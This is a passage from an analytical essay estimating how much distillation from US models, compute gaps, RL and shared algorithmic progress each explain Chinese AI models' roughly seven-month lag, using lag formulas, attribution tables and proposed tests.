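Millidge, who credits RL with the large gains, argues that distilled examples only get a model started. Labs can also get a model started without a teacher, though more slowly, by having it try each problem many times, fine-tuning it on the successful attempts and repeating the process. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. DeepSeek used neither method for R1-Zero.

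Lambert similarly thinks distillation is becoming less important as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance. After the first round of fine-tuning, he says, a lab still has "A TON of work" to do to reach the level of GLM-5.2 or K3. It has to generate and filter more examples and then run extensive RL, and the teacher model can't do that for it. Lambert does expect distillation to help when a lab moves into a new field, such as the physics tested by the CritPt benchmark, on which US labs are far ahead. A model that almost never solves such problems would need an enormous number of tries to find its first successes, and training on a teacher model's solutions would save that effort.

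*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from Interconnected, a different newsletter with a similar name, describes distillation as a shortcut for labs that lack good data. It argues that independent labs such as Moonshot depend on it more than companies such as Alibaba, which have data from their other businesses, and that losing access would be only a temporary setback. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, with the largest count of all, makes that distinction less convincing. The claim that the setback would be temporary seems more plausible, since a Chinese data industry is already emerging and labs can increasingly use their own models as teachers.

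The evidence that RL produces the largest gains is strong, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps. A lab short of chips benefits from anything that lets RL start from a higher success rate, because it spends less compute on failed attempts. Lambert himself notes that Chinese labs have trouble buying chips, and that using a US model through its interface in effect gives them access to someone else's chips. So distillation could be a small part of training and still save a lot of compute.

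### The case that the effect is large

*China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes the strongest claim. It argues that Chinese models have stayed consistently a few months behind because Chinese labs distill each new US model and release the result a few months later. Without distillation, it says, the US lead might be far larger than seven months.

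A steady lag has other possible causes, though. If both countries increase their effective compute at the same rate, the lag stays constant even if Chinese labs don't copy any outputs. It also stays constant if Chinese labs take a few months to work out the methods behind each US release. And the lag hasn't been especially steady, ranging from 4 to 14 months since 2023. SCSP estimates that the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to 9 by November 2025.

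SCSP considers distillation a serious threat, but says that the narrowing of the gap "does not establish causation" and that benchmark scores can't separate gains due to distillation from gains due to China's own engineering. Its figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude indicates the scale of the alleged effort, but not how much it improved the resulting models.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 1, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those derived from the US. Besides distillation, the second group includes smuggled chips, purchased RL environments, espionage and the use of US models to speed up research. The paper singles out distillation partly because its influence is "plausibly significant" and partly because it should be relatively easy to stop. These are good reasons for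 policymakers to focus on distillation, but they don't show that it contributes more than the others in the group.

### Is K3's weakness at hacking a sign of distillation?

K3 came close to the leading US models on many general tests but did much worse at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced offensive hacking, so examples collected from Claude would include plenty of programming and agent work but few real exploits. The government testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that outside users can hardly reach. A model trained on Claude's public outputs would therefore do well on ordinary coding tests but poorly on this one.

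The pattern fits distillation, but it would probably have looked much the same without it. K3 is also well behind in research mathematics and physics, which Claude's cyber safeguards don't block. DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on abstract puzzles, which there is no safety reason to block either. A lack of training on difficult or unusual tasks could explain all these weaknesses, while distillation through a filtered interface explains only the weakness at hacking.

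The hacking result is only weak evidence that K3 relied heavily on Claude's outputs. Suppose the result had an 80% chance of occurring if K3 did rely heavily on them and a 60% chance if it didn't. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should then raise their estimate of heavy reliance from 50% to 57%. The 80% and 60% are made up, but the chance of seeing the result without heavy reliance can't be very low, since Chinese models were behind at hacking in general.

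Better evidence comes from K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did far better than K3 on another exploit test only about three months later, after Moonshot scaled up RL. If Claude's safeguards were still blocking exploit work, Moonshot improved this ability without Claude's help. K3 probably did badly mainly because Moonshot hadn't yet trained it much on such tasks. Moonshot may still have used Claude's outputs to improve K3's ordinary coding.

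### What the measured lag leaves out

If distillation makes Chinese models better than Chinese labs could otherwise make them, the measured lag understates the US advantage. The earlier estimate that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year gives a rough idea of the size. If distillation saves compute by a factor of k, then without it Chinese labs would be further behind by

extra lag in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(12)

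A twofold saving in compute is equivalent to about 3.3 months, a threefold saving to 5.3 and a fivefold saving to 7.8. Without distillation, the average lag of seven months would become roughly 10 to 15 months. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that distillation saves compute throughout training, when it mainly helps after pretraining. They also assume that a Chinese lab without access to US models would do nothing to replace them.

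A tenfold compute gap would be expected to put Chinese models about 11 months behind US ones, but the measured lag is seven months. Even a modest 2.3-fold compute saving from training on US models' outputs would be enough to explain the difference, though other causes, such as copied methods, are also possible.

The part of the US lead hidden by training on US models' outputs is mostly an advantage in data and RL. When a Chinese lab trains on Claude's solutions to coding tasks, it gets some of the benefit of the experts Anthropic paid and the RL that made Claude good at those tasks. The two models may then score about the same, although only Anthropic has shown that it can produce such data without a stronger model to copy. Anthropic similarly argues that people wrongly take Chinese labs' quick progress as proof that chip export controls don't work, when that progress depends "in significant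 part" on American models.

The hidden lead would become visible if Chinese labs lost access to better teachers, for example because US companies kept their best models for internal use. Lambert offers a counterexample to the claim in Interconnected that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A Chinese lab could similarly pass its teacher by adding its own RL, as Moonshot may have done where K3 beat Opus 4.8. Losing these teachers would probably slow Chinese models more in fields such as research physics, where they have much further to go.

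## Can the causes be separated?

The causes can be only partly separated. A tenfold compute gap, progress in methods that both countries share and some benefit from distillation predict a lag close to the observed one. But other combinations predict the same lag, and some of them rank the causes differently. People who rank the causes also mean different things by "important".

### Three meanings of importance

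A factor's importance can mean the share of the variation in scores that it explains across models. It can also mean the number of months by which the US lead would shrink if Chinese labs had as much of the factor as US labs do. People may also call a factor important because it is hard to copy, so a lead based on it will last.

Reasoning training is important in the first of these senses but not in the others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that this training improved early reasoning models' results on tests such as GPQA and MATH about as much as ten times the compute would have. But Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months after that announcement. The leading labs in both countries now train models to reason, so giving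 Chinese labs the basic method would not reduce today's lag.

Compute is probably the hardest of the factors to copy, even if it accounts for only a modest part of the current lag. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

The share of variation also depends on which models you compare. In the MIT regression, compute accounts for more than the entire improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. But Mertens and colleagues also used the regression to track the smallest model from a major developer that could pass a low threshold on MMLU-Pro. Training compute for that model fell 50-fold over the period, while the score rose slightly. Compute's contribution was therefore negative, and the whole gain came from shared progress and the developers'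 own techniques.

Months of lag are the most useful measure for explaining the US lead, because a factor contributes to it only if the two countries differ in that factor. However, how many months each factor accounts for isn't always well defined.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a Chinese lab has 1 unit of compute and an efficiency of 1, and a US lab has 10 units and an efficiency of 3. Their effective compute is 1 and 30, so the gap is 29. (These numbers are invented.) You can close the gap by giving the Chinese lab the missing compute and then the better methods, or the other way round. The credit each factor gets depends on which you do first:

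| | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize compute first | 9 (31%) | 20 (69%) |
| Equalize methods first | 27 (93%) | 2 (7%) |
| Average of the two | 18 (62%) | 11 (38%) |

Extra compute is worth more to a lab that already has good methods, so its measured contribution depends on whether it is added before or after better methods. Neither order is more correct. Shapley averaging, which the MIT study also used, takes the mean over all possible orders, as in the last row. There are 2 orders for two factors, 6 for three and 24 for four. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used this method on image classifiers and found that compute accounted for about 30% to 55% of the improvement, depending on which models it compared.

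The average splits the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what would happen if only one cause changed. In the example, more chips alone would close 9 of the 29 units, and better methods alone would close 2. A government deciding whether to allow chip exports would want to know the effect of chips alone, which is 9 units, rather than the average of 18.

Using logarithms removes the problem in this example. The logarithm of 30 is the sum of the logarithms of 10 and 3, so compute gets 68% of the credit in either order. But this works only if a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some don't. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. A transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as many. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the transformer's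 advantage was 26-fold.

Going from the small LSTM to the large transformer is therefore equivalent to multiplying the original compute by 30 × 26 = 780. If you switch to the transformer first, you attribute a factor of 6.3 to the new design and the remaining 124 to compute, which is 72% of the gain on a log scale. If you add the compute first, you attribute a factor of 30 to compute, or 51%. The experiments were tiny by today's standards, but the paper extrapolates from them that two such changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023.

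### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose a US lab reaches some level of capability today with an amount of compute C, and a Chinese lab has C/G, where G is the size of the gap. The Chinese lab's compute grows g-fold a year. Shared improvements in methods divide the compute needed for that level by m each year, and distillation divides it by a further k. The Chinese lab reaches the level after t years, when

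(C / G) × gᵗ = C / (k × mᵗ)

Solving for t and multiplying by 12 gives

lag in months = 12 × ln(G / k) / ln(g × m)

Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The other inputs here are a tenfold gap, a threefold yearly gain from methods and a threefold saving from distillation:

| Assumptions | Lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Tenfold compute gap, no progress in methods, no distillation | 17 |
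| Tenfold compute gap, shared methods improve threefold a year | 10 |
| As above, and distillation saves a factor of three | 5.3 |

If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, as some forecasters assume, the figures would be 18, 11 and 5.5 months. The observed lag has averaged seven months, so the calculation fits fairly well. But every input is an assumption, and a reasonable change to any of them would shift the result by months.

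The rate of progress in methods is the least certain figure. The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pretraining. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now thinks the rate is closer to tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Over that range, a tenfold compute gap corresponds to a lead of 12 months at the slowest rate and 5 months at the fastest, before allowing for distillation.

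Other estimates fall inside that span or just below it. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland's best guess is that software improves 6.3-fold a year while compute grows 4.5-fold, which makes a tenfold gap worth about 8 months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score, which is close to what a trailing lab cares about. At 60-fold a year, a tenfold gap is worth less than 5 months.

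Most of these studies also assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho admits is "clearly false". This is a serious problem here because a difference between US and Chinese methods is one thing we want to measure. Ho's tenfold rate includes better data as well as better algorithms, and possibly some gains from distillation, so multiplying it by a separate saving from distillation could count the same gain twice.

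The calculation also assumes that a lab gets better methods just by waiting. If a method helps only in large training runs, a Chinese lab has to acquire the compute before it can benefit. In the extreme case where all the gains from methods come from greater scale, those gains increase the gap and the rate of catching up in the same proportion, so a tenfold gap again corresponds to 17 months.

Finally, the fivefold growth in compute is a long-run trend, but Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that the top labs' growth will depend more closely on total chip production within a few years. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. If the labs' training compute grew at that rate and methods still improved threefold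 a year, a tenfold gap would equal nearly 14 months of progress.

### Four ways to get seven months

Each of these four sets of assumptions predicts the average lag almost exactly. In all four, training compute grows fivefold a year. The "US edge" column shows any US advantage in data and RL as an equivalent amount of compute.

| Scenario | Compute gap | US edge in data and RL | Yearly gain from shared methods | Saving from distillation | Lag (months) |
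|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest distillation | 10 | None | 3 | 2 | 7.1 |
| Fast shared progress | 10 | None | 10 | None | 7.1 |
| Smaller compute gap | 5 | None | 3 | None | 7.1 |
| Strong US data and RL | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7.1 |

If distillation is modest, the compute gap adds 10 months to the US lead and distillation cuts it by 3. If the US has a strong edge in data and RL, that edge adds 6 months and the compute gap only 4, so compute is no longer the main cause. The compute gap is larger than 2.5-fold for MiniMax and Zhipu, but it might not be for the richest Chinese companies.

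The lag alone can't distinguish between these scenarios. Compute ranks first in most of them because separate evidence suggests the compute gap is close to tenfold, but that evidence is mostly about spending at fairly small companies. The calculation also can't rank data against RL, because it combines them into a single number.

A seven-month lag could arise without any difference in resources. A Chinese lab with as many chips as OpenAI would still be seven months behind if it spent four months working out each new American method and three months training a model with it. In that case, extra chips would help only by speeding up those two steps.

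A change in the pace of progress could help show whether Chinese models lag because of a fixed delay or a shortage of effective compute. If the cause is a fixed ratio between US and Chinese effective compute, faster progress in shared methods should reduce the number of months by which Chinese models lag. If the cause is a fixed delay, the lag in months should stay the same while the difference in capability grows. Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up when reasoning models arrived, but the lag has varied too much since 2023 to show which pattern fits better.

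### How the ranking could change

Distillation will matter less if US labs keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. Under the "modest distillation" assumptions, losing the twofold saving would eventually add about three months to the lag. Withholding models would also make other kinds of copying harder. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that competitors learn a lot just by talking to a model or reading the document published with it.

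Compute may matter more as AI takes over more of AI research. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that with roughly ten times China's compute, the US can run proportionally more AI workers, including AI researchers. There are already signs that AI helps. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. METR (2026) cites self-reported researcher productivity gains of around fourfold from Anthropic and twofold from its own work, though both sources urge great caution.

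AI systems that do research would still need chips to run experiments. AI Futures Project models a case in which AI increases the research workforce a thousandfold, with each AI researcher as good as the best humans. Progress speeds up only 25-fold because experiments become the bottleneck. If that is roughly right, a lab with few chips can't make up for the shortage by adding researchers, whether human or AI.

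The effect on the lag depends on whether the resulting methods spread. If US methods improved fourfold a year and Chinese methods threefold, the lag would grow by about a month each year. If the methods spread quickly, both countries would progress faster and the lag in months would shrink, though each month of lag would represent a larger difference in capability.

China's own chip production is unlikely to close the compute gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with the equivalent of 23 million for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times China's usable memory supply that year would raise Huawei's output to only about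 11% of Nvidia's.

Meanwhile, the leading US labs are buying compute faster than before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If US training compute grew fivefold a year and a Chinese lab's grew 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would double each year, and the Chinese lab would fall about three months further behind annually.

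US policy could change this faster than Huawei can. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide over three times as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

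China could also concentrate the chips it has. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, with OpenAI holding 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China puts 10% of the world's compute into a single project, while the leading US project has 15–20%. The US project would then have at most twice as much compute, which amounts to a lead of about three months by the formula above. A Chinese project of that size would also be the best available test of how much compute matters.

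### Observations that would help

A Chinese lab with as much compute as OpenAI would catch up completely in the "modest distillation" scenario, but would still be about three months behind in the "strong US data and RL" scenario.

The chips for a very large Chinese training run already exist. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. If each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, the data center could repeat the pretraining of Kimi K3 in about four to seven days. Huawei's chips fall short of their rated performance in practice, and one lab is unlikely to get the whole site. But a Chinese lab could soon use far more compute than Moonshot used for Kimi K3.

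The delivery company Meituan may be an early case. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the company's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those chips match the average Huawei chip of 2026, the cluster has about as much computing power as 30,000 H100s. That is plenty to train a model of K2's size but far less than OpenAI has. A disappointing model from one well-equipped company would also prove little, since xAI and Meta have fallen behind despite their resources. We would need to observe several Chinese labs with ample compute for a year or more.

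A long period in which Chinese labs had no access to US models would help show how much distillation contributes. If distillation saves them two to three times the compute, their lag should grow by about three to five months. The change would take at least one new generation of models to appear, because the labs would still have the outputs they had already collected. If the lag stayed the same, that would suggest that distillation adds little or that the labs had found a good substitute.

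Measuring the pretraining loss of US and Chinese base models on the same text would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Kaplan notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If Chinese base models were ten months behind US ones while the finished models were five months behind, pretraining would be the larger problem, and Chinese post-training would be making up for some of it.

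Converting a loss into months would be hard, though. The loss of OpenAI's models fell so slowly until February 2026 that an error of 0.01 in measuring a Chinese model's loss could shift its apparent lag by more than five months. OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since then, so the same error would shift the lag by less than one month. The comparison would therefore be much more precise for Chinese models that have passed OpenAI's level of early 2026.

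The most direct test would be to combine each country's base models with each country's post-training. A US lab could test three of the four combinations. It could download Kimi K3, find or recreate its base version, apply the lab's own post-training and compare the result with both the original K3 and the lab's own finished model. Cursor has already done something similar for coding with Kimi K2.5. Testing the fourth combination, a US base model with Chinese post-training, would require a US lab to share an unreleased base model. Without that, researchers could measure how much a Chinese base model gains from US post-training, but not how much a Chinese lab would gain from a US base model.
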